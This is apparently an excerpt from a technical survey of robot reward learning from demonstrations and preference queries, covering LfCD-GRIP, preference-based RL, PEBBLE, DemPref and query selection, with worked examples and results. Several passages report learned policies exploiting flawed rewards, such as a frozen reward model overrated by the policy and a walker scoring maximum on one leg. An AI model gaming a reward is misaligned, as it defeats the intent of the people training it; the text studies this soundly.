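Sometimes the person knows what to do but the controls keep them from demonstrating it well. A joystick may move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so the person steers it in a series of straight segments, even though the arm could move diagonally. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases called LfCD-GRIP.

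The method learns a measure of progress that depends only on the state, so the restrictions on the person's actions don't affect it directly. A neural network f learns to output δⁿ for a demonstrated state with n steps left to the goal, where δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, a state 32 steps away has a value of 0.19, and the goal has a value of 1. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is f(s′) − f(s).

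An earlier method used the same reward but trained f towards 0 on every state in the robot's own attempts. A robot that left the demonstrated path to try a shortcut therefore took an immediate penalty. LfCD-GRIP instead uses familiar states as anchors and fills in the values between them:

1. It runs the network several times with random parts switched off. If the estimates for a state agree as closely as they do for demonstrated states, it trusts them.
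2. When an attempt passes through two trusted states, it assigns the states between them evenly spaced numbers of steps left.
3. Early in training it replaces most of these values with 0, and it relies on them more as training continues.

Suppose a demonstrator who cannot move diagonally goes 16 squares right and then 16 down. The robot leaves this path with 24 steps left, cuts the corner with 8 diagonal moves and rejoins it with 8 steps left. Interpolation reduces the steps left by 2 per diagonal move, so f rises from 0.29 through 0.44 at the midpoint to 0.66, a gain that took the demonstrator 16 moves. Both routes earn the same total reward, but the shortcut earns it sooner, which is better when later rewards count for less.

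In a grid task of this kind, the demonstrator took 32 steps and the shortest route took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2, and no other method beat the demonstrator. In a continuous maze, where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, LfCD-GRIP cut the average from 264 steps to about 103. The earlier method, which doesn't interpolate, averaged 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress instead of copying actions. Interpolation matters more when the better route leaves the demonstrated states entirely. SSRR never learned a successful policy from demonstrations with restricted actions, even though it outperformed D-REX on the walking robots.

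People recorded 550 demonstrations of picking up a cube with a simulated WidowX arm, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. After training in simulation, the LfCD-GRIP policy completed the task on a physical arm in 12 seconds, while a policy trained to copy the demonstrations took 100 seconds. The paper reports this as ten times faster, but it is about eight times faster. The task was simple, with the cube in one of three positions and the robot given its location directly instead of having to find it with a camera.

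If speed is the only problem, the robot may not need a reward. *VOLT* (2026) finds that speeding up every action causes failures where the task needs precision, so it shortens only selected segments of the demonstrations before training. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) learns a natural pace from people using handheld devices and applies it to slower remote-controlled demonstrations. Selecting the fastest demonstrations helped little. They were 1.5 times as fast as the average, but the policy trained on them was only 1.07 times as fast. Retiming preserves the route, so a robot taught by joystick would still follow the straight segments, but faster.

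### When a shortcut is not an improvement

LfCD-GRIP defines progress as getting closer to a recognisable goal state, so it can't be used for tasks without a clear end, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Its success also depends on when it relies on its own estimates. When the researchers used the interpolated values at full strength from the start, the robot never learned to pick up an object. In the grid task, training the network on the demonstrations for 10 rounds instead of 2 raised the average number of steps from 25.2 to 33.5, which is worse than the demonstrator.

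A more basic problem is that the method assumes the person would have taken the shortcut if the controls had allowed it. In the cup example, the person guiding the arm along path A goes round the vase on purpose. If the robot tries path B, it leaves the demonstrated path near the start and rejoins it at the spot. Interpolation then credits every state in between with rapid progress, including the collision. If the robot's sensors register the fallen vase, the final state may look unfamiliar and the confidence check may reject it. Otherwise, the robot learns to drive through the vase. This is a version of choice set misspecification, because the robot treats path A as the best the person could do, when the person had rejected path B.

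### Comparisons without a person's answers

T-REX used the same loss whether runs were ranked by crowd workers' answers or by the order in which a program produced them, and D-REX used it with runs ranked by noise level. The loss depends on which run ranks higher, but that ranking doesn't have to come from someone answering a preference query. Robometer applies this idea on a much larger scale.

In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) build comparisons from a few demonstrations and many of the robot's attempts. At each moment of an attempt, they estimate how much of a demonstration it has covered so far, in order. A clip's score is the progress at its end minus the progress just before it starts, and the higher-scoring clip in each pair is the preferred one. They score each clip against the demonstration it matches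 best and discard near-ties. The policy then trains directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. On simulated manipulation tasks, this worked better than standard supervised fine-tuning.

Comparisons made this way take almost no effort, and correct ones are very informative. For a linear reward, each comparison rules out all the weights that would reverse it. Brown and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that seven random, correct comparisons are enough to eliminate about 99% of the wrong weights. But a faulty rule can eliminate the right weights just as quickly. Further answers tend to correct a person's occasional slips, whereas a faulty rule introduces the same error into every pair it labels. In the example where the demonstrator always knocks the vase, more noisy runs would only strengthen D-REX's inference that collisions are good.

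The same attempt can also score well under one rule and badly under another. Luu and colleagues give little credit to an attempt that skips intermediate stages of a demonstration, so their rule would mark down both the diagonal shortcut that LfCD-GRIP rewards and the straight path through the vase, which LfCD-GRIP may reward by mistake. Demonstrations and attempts alone don't show whether the person took the long way round by choice or because of the joystick, but asking the person to compare the two routes would.

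## Preference queries about the learner's own attempts

A robot can gather a person's preferences while it practises by showing them pairs of its own attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for policies and rewards that are neural networks. The robot learns by trying the task, without watching anyone demonstrate it. The person only has to recognise the better of two clips, which helps when the robot's body is too unlike a human one for a person to steer it well.

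### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from these attempts. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. Training minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss as in T-REX, with two additions. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which pushes their scores together. The system discards "can't tell" answers. The model also assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time, so a predicted probability P becomes 0.9·P + 0.05. If the person mistakenly picks a clip to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, this adjustment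 reduces the loss from 6.9 to 3.0, so one mistake distorts the reward less.

The clips are short to save the person's time. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame, and single frames worked much worse because they give too little context. Because the reward model scores everything the person never sees, the person only had to judge less than 1% of the learner's experience.

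### Backflips and simulated walking

The first tests, in 2017, used eight simulated control tasks, most of them locomotion. With 700 answers from people, the learner nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, or between 35 minutes and an hour in total. With 1,400 answers generated by a program from the true reward, the learner did slightly better than one trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually precedes a reward. On one task, people's answers worked better than the program's, apparently because they had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

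The backflip had no existing reward function. The researchers answered 900 queries themselves in less than an hour, and from their answers a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Another 800 queries taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. The evidence for both results is video, and the people who answered the queries knew how the algorithm worked.

The queries had to continue throughout training. When all of them came at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

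### When every early attempt is bad

A quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks were between attempts by an untrained policy that moved at random. Early comparisons have a cold-start problem because a comparison can teach the robot only about features that differ between the two attempts, and early attempts often don't differ in ways that matter for success.

In the cup example, suppose the robot knocks the vase and drops the cup after half a metre in one early attempt, and does not move in another. Their features are (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0), and with the person's weights (3, −1.5, −1) their rewards are −2 and 0. The person therefore prefers the motionless attempt 88% of the time, which teaches the robot to keep still. No number of similar comparisons would reveal the weight on delivery, because neither attempt delivers the cup and so that weight has no effect on the probability.

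The problem is milder when people can see partial progress. In the racing game Enduro, random play rarely overtakes another car, but contractors favoured clips in which the learner came closer to doing so. The learner eventually scored higher than the same algorithm trained on the game's points. Tasks with several stages are harder. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that a person can't say where a block should go until the robot has learned to grasp it.

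### Demonstrations, preferences and both in nine Atari games

Demonstrations can give the person something worth comparing from the start. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by training learners on demonstrations alone, preferences alone, and both.

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. In the combined method, the policy first imitates these episodes, and the first comparisons use clips of the imitator instead of a random player. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in the 2017 loop, but the demonstrations stay in the training data, and an extra loss continues to push the policy towards the demonstrator's actions. One variant also generates up to 1,000 labels automatically, each ranking a clip from a demonstration above a clip of the early imitator.

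In most runs, a program answered the queries according to the game's score. The table shows the average scores with 6,800 answers, the demonstrator's average, and the score of a learner that had both the demonstrations and the true reward.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
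| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no number given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations made the largest difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip contains any and the answer is a tie. A policy that starts by imitating an expert reaches places where the clips differ. In Q*bert, training with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers worked better than training with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement.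 Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

The demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, and they hurt performance in Enduro. The demonstrator was a weak Enduro player, and the extra loss kept pulling the policy towards that style of play. When Ibarz and colleagues phased this loss out during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still needed the guidance. The automatic labels had a similar drawback in Breakout. The demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks, so the labels ranked mediocre play too highly.

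According to the paper's results section, adding preferences to imitation improved the score in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye, but the abstract puts the number at seven. In Private Eye, preferences without the automatic labels made the imitating policy much worse.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the combined method with contractors answering the queries. Results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also caused unwanted behaviour by trying to teach useful habits. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down every death, which the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball, so the policy could sometimes benefit from missing it to get an easy hit after the restart.

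Comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference. A pair with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. In Seaquest, the labels therefore did not show how much larger the reward is for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies, which was one reason for the low scores.

### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than one trained alongside its reward model, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, as policies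 do with a fixed success classifier.

In the normal loop, such behaviour appears in the clips and the person ranks it lower. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily in that loop, but lasting exploitation occurred only when the reward model was frozen. The later queries therefore correct the reward in the situations the policy currently reaches, and a reward model that worked for one learner may fail with the next. This weakens a main argument for learning a reward, that a robot can reuse it.

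### Asking fewer questions

At 750 answers an hour, 6,800 answers take nine hours. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of answers needed in two ways. Before the first query, the learner explores, and its reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the nearest states it has already visited. This leads it to unfamiliar situations, so it has more varied clips to show. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, so old attempts remain useful for training.

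On three simulated walking and running tasks, training with 1,400 answers from a program matched training on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own equivalent target even with as many as 2,100 answers. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to backflip with 50 of their own answers, compared with 900 in 2017, although the evidence for both backflip results is videos of a few runs. Another 200 answers corrected a simulated walker that earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg.

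Manipulation tasks needed far more answers. According to Hejna and Sadigh, PEBBLE used 25,000 to learn to open a drawer and up to 50,000 for other tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Exploring beforehand helped little in these tasks, probably because a robot that moves at random rarely touches the right object.

Hejna and Sadigh instead pretrained the reward model on other tasks. They used meta-learning, as Watch, Try, Learn does, but applied it to the reward instead of the policy. They trained starting weights from which the reward network can adapt to a new task in a few updates. Whenever a new batch of answers arrives, the network restarts from those weights and adapts to all the answers so far. On five of six unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, this method matched training on the true reward with a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE used. Pretraining used about 1.5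 million comparisons, which a program labelled from the known rewards of ten earlier tasks. The method therefore saves a person's time on each new task, provided that similar tasks with known rewards already exist.

With this method, one experienced user taught a simulated arm to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely with the same user. On a door-closing task, PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door. In a separate test with four users on a simple reaching task, performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

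The method also improved results on a physical Franka arm, but it did not succeed reliably. Policies trained in simulation with program-generated answers finished about 6 centimetres from the target in two reaching tasks, compared with 10 and 13 for PEBBLE. The researchers' standard for success was finishing within 2.5 centimetres.

Hejna and Sadigh also compared preferences with examples of success. A simulated robot had to run at a set speed, which is hard to show in a single state. It learned better from 200 comparisons than from 200 example states, even when an expert policy produced the states. When the examples had the right speed but arbitrary joint positions, the example-based method failed completely.

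### Vision-language models that answer for the person

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can replace the person altogether. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), the model receives two images from the robot's attempts and a description of the goal. It first describes how well each image meets the goal, then turns that description into a preference. If it finds no difference, the system leaves that pair out. The reward model trains on these preferences in the usual way. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to a fixed set of recordings from a physical robot.

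This removes the limit on the number of queries. However, two still images can show which cup is nearer the spot but not which arm moved more smoothly.

A simpler alternative skips the comparison and scores each image by how closely it matches the written goal. The model converts both into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots this reward over an expert's run, where it should rise steadily, and finds that it follows the progress only roughly. It concludes that such rewards are too coarse for manipulation and that human feedback is still essential to refine them.

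By 2026, Luu and colleagues' method and Robometer were deriving comparisons from recorded runs, so nobody had to answer queries about each new task. But automatic judges still make errors like Robometer's in the drawer experiment, so human judgement remains a useful check even where it is no longer the main source of data.

### Accumulated reward or regret

All these methods assume that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that the behaviour in the clip gave up compared with acting perfectly. When actions have predictable results,

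regret = V*(first state) − [rewards during the clip + V*(last state)],

where V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given state.

Suppose one clip shows the arm carrying the cup 0.2 metres along path A, and another shows it carrying the cup the same distance the wrong way. The only reward in each clip is −0.2 for distance, so they tie on accumulated reward. V* is 2 at the start, the reward of path A. After the first clip, V* is 2.2 because only 0.8 metres remain, and the regret is 2 − (−0.2 + 2.2) = 0. After the second, V* is 1.8 because 1.2 metres remain, and the regret is 0.4. With β = 1, a person who judges by regret prefers the first clip 60% of the time.

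Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers, comparisons based on regret always identify which policies are best, while comparisons based on accumulated reward may not. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted answers stay the same. But the robot now earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Unlike adding 10 to every complete trajectory, adding a constant to every step can change which policy is best when some runs take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so for a different reason.

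Knox and colleagues tested both models on answers from online workers about a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted the answers better and led to better policies. But to judge by regret, people have to know what the best action would have been, which is easy in a small game and much harder with an unfamiliar robot. If people do answer by regret while the algorithm assumes accumulated reward, the network learns how good each action is compared with the best one, and the algorithm uses that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the effects of this mistake.

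Instructions can push people towards either standard. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events visible in the clip, which favours accumulated reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues trained some participants to judge by accumulated reward and others by regret, and gave a control group no such training. Each trained group's answers moved towards the standard it had learned, so training can make answers fit a chosen preference model better. Training in regret also produced better reward functions than no training, while training in accumulated reward produced comparatively poor ones. However, only the training in accumulated reward carried over to a new game, perhaps because regret takes more effort to work out.

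### Near-ties and the display

Even people with a clear standard answer unreliably when two clips are almost equally good. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 1, a person picks the better clip only 52% of the time. Such pairs come up often because many algorithms choose queries on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Hejna and Sadigh found that the clips in these queries often looked identical to people. They let users skip queries and included more randomly chosen pairs.

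The display used to show the clips may also affect people's answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare routes that a wheeled robot took past a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in first-person video and in video from above, which gave 2,325 answers. Between any two displays, participants gave the same answer to 67% to 69% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%.

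Some of this disagreement would have occurred even without a change of display. If people picked their preferred route 80% of the time, two answers to the same query would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The study did not repeat queries within a display, so it can't separate this ordinary inconsistency from an effect of the display. Participants did tend to choose shorter and straighter routes on flat screens, though, some of which passed closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance.

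De Heuvel and colleagues also trained a separate reward model and policy on the answers from each display. The closest approach to the person averaged 1.33 metres with the virtual-reality answers and 1.20 metres with the answers from overhead video, compared with 1.25 metres for a policy trained without preferences. The policy trained on answers from first-person video took longer detours, averaging 5.4 metres against 4.9 for the other policies. Chance differences in training may account for part of these gaps, since there was only one reward model per display. They recommend using the same display throughout data collection, because a reward model trained on a mixture could misread a change of viewpoint as a change in what people want.

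## Demonstrations followed by preference queries on a Fetch robot arm

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with thousands of comparisons in Atari games, but someone training a physical robot arm may be willing to answer only 15 or so. DemPref, which is designed for that situation, assumes a linear reward, tracks how plausible each set of weights is, and chooses its questions carefully. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced the method (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, 2019) and tested it on a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues changed how it chooses questions and argued that demonstrations should always come first (*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020).

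### Two updates to one belief

The robot's belief b(w) gives a probability to every possible list of weights w. At the start, all weights whose overall length is at most 1 are equally likely. After L demonstrations, the belief becomes

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β_D · w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)]),

where P(w) is the starting belief, β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Each answer q to a query Q then updates the belief again:

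bᵢ₊₁(w) ∝ bᵢ(w) · P(q | Q, w).

For a query with two options, P(q | Q, w) is the Bradley-Terry probability.

The first formula leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann model to keep the calculation simple, even though the denominator depends on w. The formula therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if they give other trajectories a higher one.

The cup example shows what each update contributes. Suppose there are three candidates for what the person cares about, with β = 1 throughout. (The longest candidate weight list has length 3.5, but dividing all the weights by 3.5 and multiplying β by 3.5 would give the same probabilities.) The person demonstrates path A, which goes round the vase, and then says path A is better than path B, which hits the vase.

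| What the person cares about | Weights w | Before | After demonstrating A | After choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, vase, short path | (3, −1.5, −1) | 33% | 49% | 64% |
| Delivery, short path | (3, 0, −1) | 33% | 49% | 33% |
| Vase, short path | (0, −1.5, −1) | 33% | 2% | 3% |

Path A earns rewards of 2, 2 and −1 under the three candidates, so the demonstration multiplies the candidates' probabilities by 7.39, 7.39 and 0.37 before rescaling. This almost rules out the third candidate, in which the person doesn't want the cup delivered, but doesn't change the relative probability of the first two. The query helps distinguish those two because a person who minds the vase chooses path A 73% of the time, compared with 38% for a person who doesn't.

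With the denominator included, the candidates would have had probabilities of 52%, 28% and 19% after the demonstration. In the full model, the person's decision not to take the shorter path B is evidence that they care about the vase. DemPref's formula leaves out that evidence, so the queries have to establish whether the person cares about the vase.

### Why volume removal favours identical options

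Palan and colleagues chose queries by volume removal, a method that Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) for cars and other systems with continuous motion. The method generates new trajectories for each query instead of picking them from a list. In simulated driving, it learned the reward faster than methods that chose queries without using what they had already learned about the reward.

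An answer multiplies the belief at each w by a probability between 0 and 1. Before rescaling, the total belief therefore shrinks, and the amount that disappears is the volume removed. The robot looks for the query that removes the most on average. Let p_k be the probability that the person picks option k, averaged over the robot's belief. That answer removes a share 1 − p_k of the volume, so for a query with K options

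expected volume removed = Σ p_k(1 − p_k) = 1 − Σ p_k².

Because the p_k add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/K, when they are all equal. No query can therefore remove more than 1 − 1/K. A query that shows the same trajectory K times reaches this maximum, since the person picks each copy with probability 1/K. But the answer gives no information about w, because it shrinks the belief by the same factor at every w and rescaling restores it exactly.

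Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) first published this result in *Asking Easy Questions*. Their proof squares the probabilities before averaging over w, while the sampled objective squares them afterwards, but the bound is the same. They explain that volume removal works in practice because its search usually stops at a local optimum before finding the useless global one. Even so, volume removal tends to produce options that are hard to tell apart. For example, a robot that knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

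### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

The repair is to choose queries by information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about w. It equals

information gain = H(average answer probabilities) − average of H(answer probabilities for each w).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two options it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the people the robot considers possible. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

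The table scores the possible queries in the cup example after the demonstration of path A. Path C leaves the arm where it is.

| Query | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Path A or path A | 0.500 | 0 |
| Path A or path B | 0.493 | 0.093 |
| Path B or path C | 0.307 | 0.089 |
| Path A or path C | 0.232 | 0.034 |

Volume removal ranks the useless query first, while information gain ranks it last, because the robot and the person are both uncertain about the answer by exactly 1 bit and the difference is zero. The best query compares paths A and B. The robot's uncertainty there is 0.99 bits and the person's is 0.90, so the answer yields less than 0.1 bits. With β = 1, people choose their less preferred option so often that the robot learns little from one answer.

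Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per query, the robot in this example would ask nothing. Adding an "About Equal" answer also helps, because it lets the person report near-ties and showing the same path twice no longer removes the most volume.

### Should demonstrations come first?

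Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that giving the demonstrations first and then choosing queries yields at least as much information about w as the reverse order. Their proof divides the total into two parts. The demonstrations D contribute I(w; D), the information they carry about w, whenever the person gives them. The remaining part is what the answers add once the robot has the demonstrations. The key inequality is

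information from queries chosen with D, given D ≥ information from queries chosen without D, given D.

For a single query, this follows because the robot picks the query with the highest information gain under its belief after the demonstrations, and its options include the query it would have picked without them.

The same reasoning doesn't hold for several queries, because DemPref is greedy. It picks the best next query without planning the ones after it, since finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general. The best first query doesn't always begin the best sequence, so a greedy robot that uses the demonstrations could choose a worse sequence than it would have without them.

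Suppose the demonstration leaves eight almost equally likely candidates and the person never makes a mistake. Questions Y and Z each divide the candidates in half, and together they narrow eight down to two, a gain of 2 bits. Question X also divides the eight in half, but after either answer, Y and Z can each only split the remaining four 3 to 1, so asking X and then Y gains 1.81 bits. The greedy robot still starts with X if X splits its belief slightly more evenly than Y and Z do. Before the demonstration, its belief may have tilted slightly the other way and led it to ask Y and Z. In that case, asking the questions before the demonstration would have gained more.

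The theorem holds for a robot that plans the best possible sequence, since it could always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstrations. The proof lacks the further argument needed for greedy queries. *Asking Easy Questions* claims that greedily chosen queries come close to the best sequence, but the later paper says that information gain offers no such guarantee when each question depends on earlier answers.

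Even for one query, the theorem assumes that the timing doesn't affect what the person demonstrates. Somebody who has just answered ten questions about the vase might give a more useful demonstration than somebody who has answered none.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the order of demonstrations and queries in four simulated tasks: driving, tossing an object into a basket, reaching with a Fetch arm, and controlling an abstract linear system. In each of 100 runs per task, a simulated person with random reward weights answered 15 queries. The robot received one demonstration before the queries, after them, or not at all. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and those in the robot's belief. Alignment is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

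Having a demonstration made a large difference, especially after only a few queries. The order mattered much less, though alignment was consistently a little higher when the demonstration came first. The researchers used only one demonstration because more would have made the gap between the two orders very small. That demonstration was the best trajectory for the simulated person in a set of 500,000 queries. The test therefore supports putting a good demonstration first, but a flawed one might not have the same effect.

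### How many queries a demonstration replaces

Palan and colleagues measured how much a demonstration helped in three simulated tasks, using volume removal and eight runs per condition. The table shows how many queries the robot needed to reach the same alignment with and without one demonstration.

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
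| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 answers. The paper describes runs of only 25 queries, so the figures of 30 and 35 must come from longer runs or extrapolation.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in the landing task, but in driving they helped only during the first ten queries. On the Fetch task, three did worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations. An optimiser generated them from the true reward, but good motions are harder to find for an arm than for a car. Additional poor demonstrations led the robot to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

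For example, suppose the person in the cup example minds the vase but fumbles the controls and demonstrates path B. DemPref's formula then makes it 4.5 times as probable that the person ignores the vase as that they mind it. If the person then consistently prefers path A to path B, three answers are enough to make minding the vase more probable. After three fumbled demonstrations, the ratio is 90 and reversing it takes seven answers, because the formula treats each demonstration as independent evidence.

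A lower β_D limits the damage by giving demonstrations less weight. Bıyık and colleagues generally set it to 0.02 but raised it to 0.2 for the ordering test, where the demonstration was free of human error.

Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in the queries, so that at least one option is reasonable. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the winner replaces the demonstration in the next query. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, the robot needed 10 queries to reach an alignment that took the ordinary method well over 25. With a good demonstration, the ordinary method needed about 20.

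### Fifteen people training the arm

In the main user study, 15 people taught a physical Fetch arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Six had robotics experience, but none had used the system before. They controlled the arm from a keyboard. Each person taught the robot with two methods, in varying order. With inverse reinforcement learning they gave five demonstrations, and with DemPref they gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries chosen by volume removal. The robot then trained in simulation on each learned reward, and participants watched it perform in a scene different from the one used for teaching.

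| Question to participants | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which robot did the task better? | DemPref | 0.0201 |
| Which system would you prefer for a similar task? | DemPref | 0.0201 |
| How easy was each system to use? | No significant difference | 0.297 |

Surprisingly, the robot often didn't try to reach the target when it used the reward learned from five demonstrations. The algorithm had given too much weight to avoiding the block, and in one of the test scenes the block stood closer to the arm, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. This is a case of reward ambiguity. The demonstrations all came from one scene, where the arm could reach the target and still keep its distance from the block, so they gave little information about how to trade off the two goals. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied scenes and better features would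 have helped.

Many participants struggled with the keyboard, which may have affected the comparison. The researchers had chosen to compare five demonstrations with one demonstration plus 15 queries because both taught a simulated robot about equally well. The participants' demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones, which hurt the method that relied entirely on demonstrations.

Each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 queries meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. One participant found the queries hard to interpret and would have liked to know, for instance, which trajectory avoided collisions better.

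The results show that one demonstration and 15 queries worked better than five demonstrations. They don't show that the single demonstration was necessary, because no group in this study used preferences alone. The only evidence that it was needed comes from simulation, where a demonstration saved ten queries on the Fetch task, or about seven and a half minutes at 45 seconds each. Whether it would save a person time depends on how long they take to learn the keyboard controls.

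### A study of easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues later compared information gain with volume removal in a study without demonstrations. Fifteen people answered queries about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered queries about the physical Fetch arm. Each person answered 30 queries per task, half from each method in random order, and rated how easy each query was. To save time, the robot picked from 500,000 queries prepared in advance.

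People rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out this comparison for the Fetch arm because the optimisation would have taken too long.

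Simulations with 100 runs per task suggest that easier questions lead to better rewards because people answer them more accurately. Simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to information-gain queries than to volume-removal queries, especially at the beginning, and the robot learned faster in all four tasks. Information gain kept its advantage when "About Equal" was available, although that option helped volume removal considerably.

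Bıyık and colleagues mention later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has learned less than it has. Someone who has already answered several questions about the vase may reasonably wonder why the robot is showing itself knocking the vase over again.

### Difficulty of demonstrating

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested three alternatives to the keyboard used in the Fetch study. Eight people demonstrated three tasks by guiding an arm by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. The robot replayed each recorded motion at least three times unless doing so was unsafe. The table shows the share of successful replays, with the average length of a demonstration in brackets.

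| Control method | Putting a peg in a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 88% (17 s) | 83% (20 s) | 58% (24 s) |
| Joystick | 99% (26 s) | 80% (39 s) | 53% (65 s) |
| Hand gestures | 93% (38 s) | 72% (42 s) | 49% (75 s) |

The joystick worked best for the peg task, where the gripper mostly approached from above. Guiding the arm by hand was faster and more successful for the other two tasks, which required the arm to turn precisely or stay in contact with something. Even with hand guidance, more than 40% of replays of the cable task failed. People usually understood the task, but slipping grips and poor alignment were common problems.

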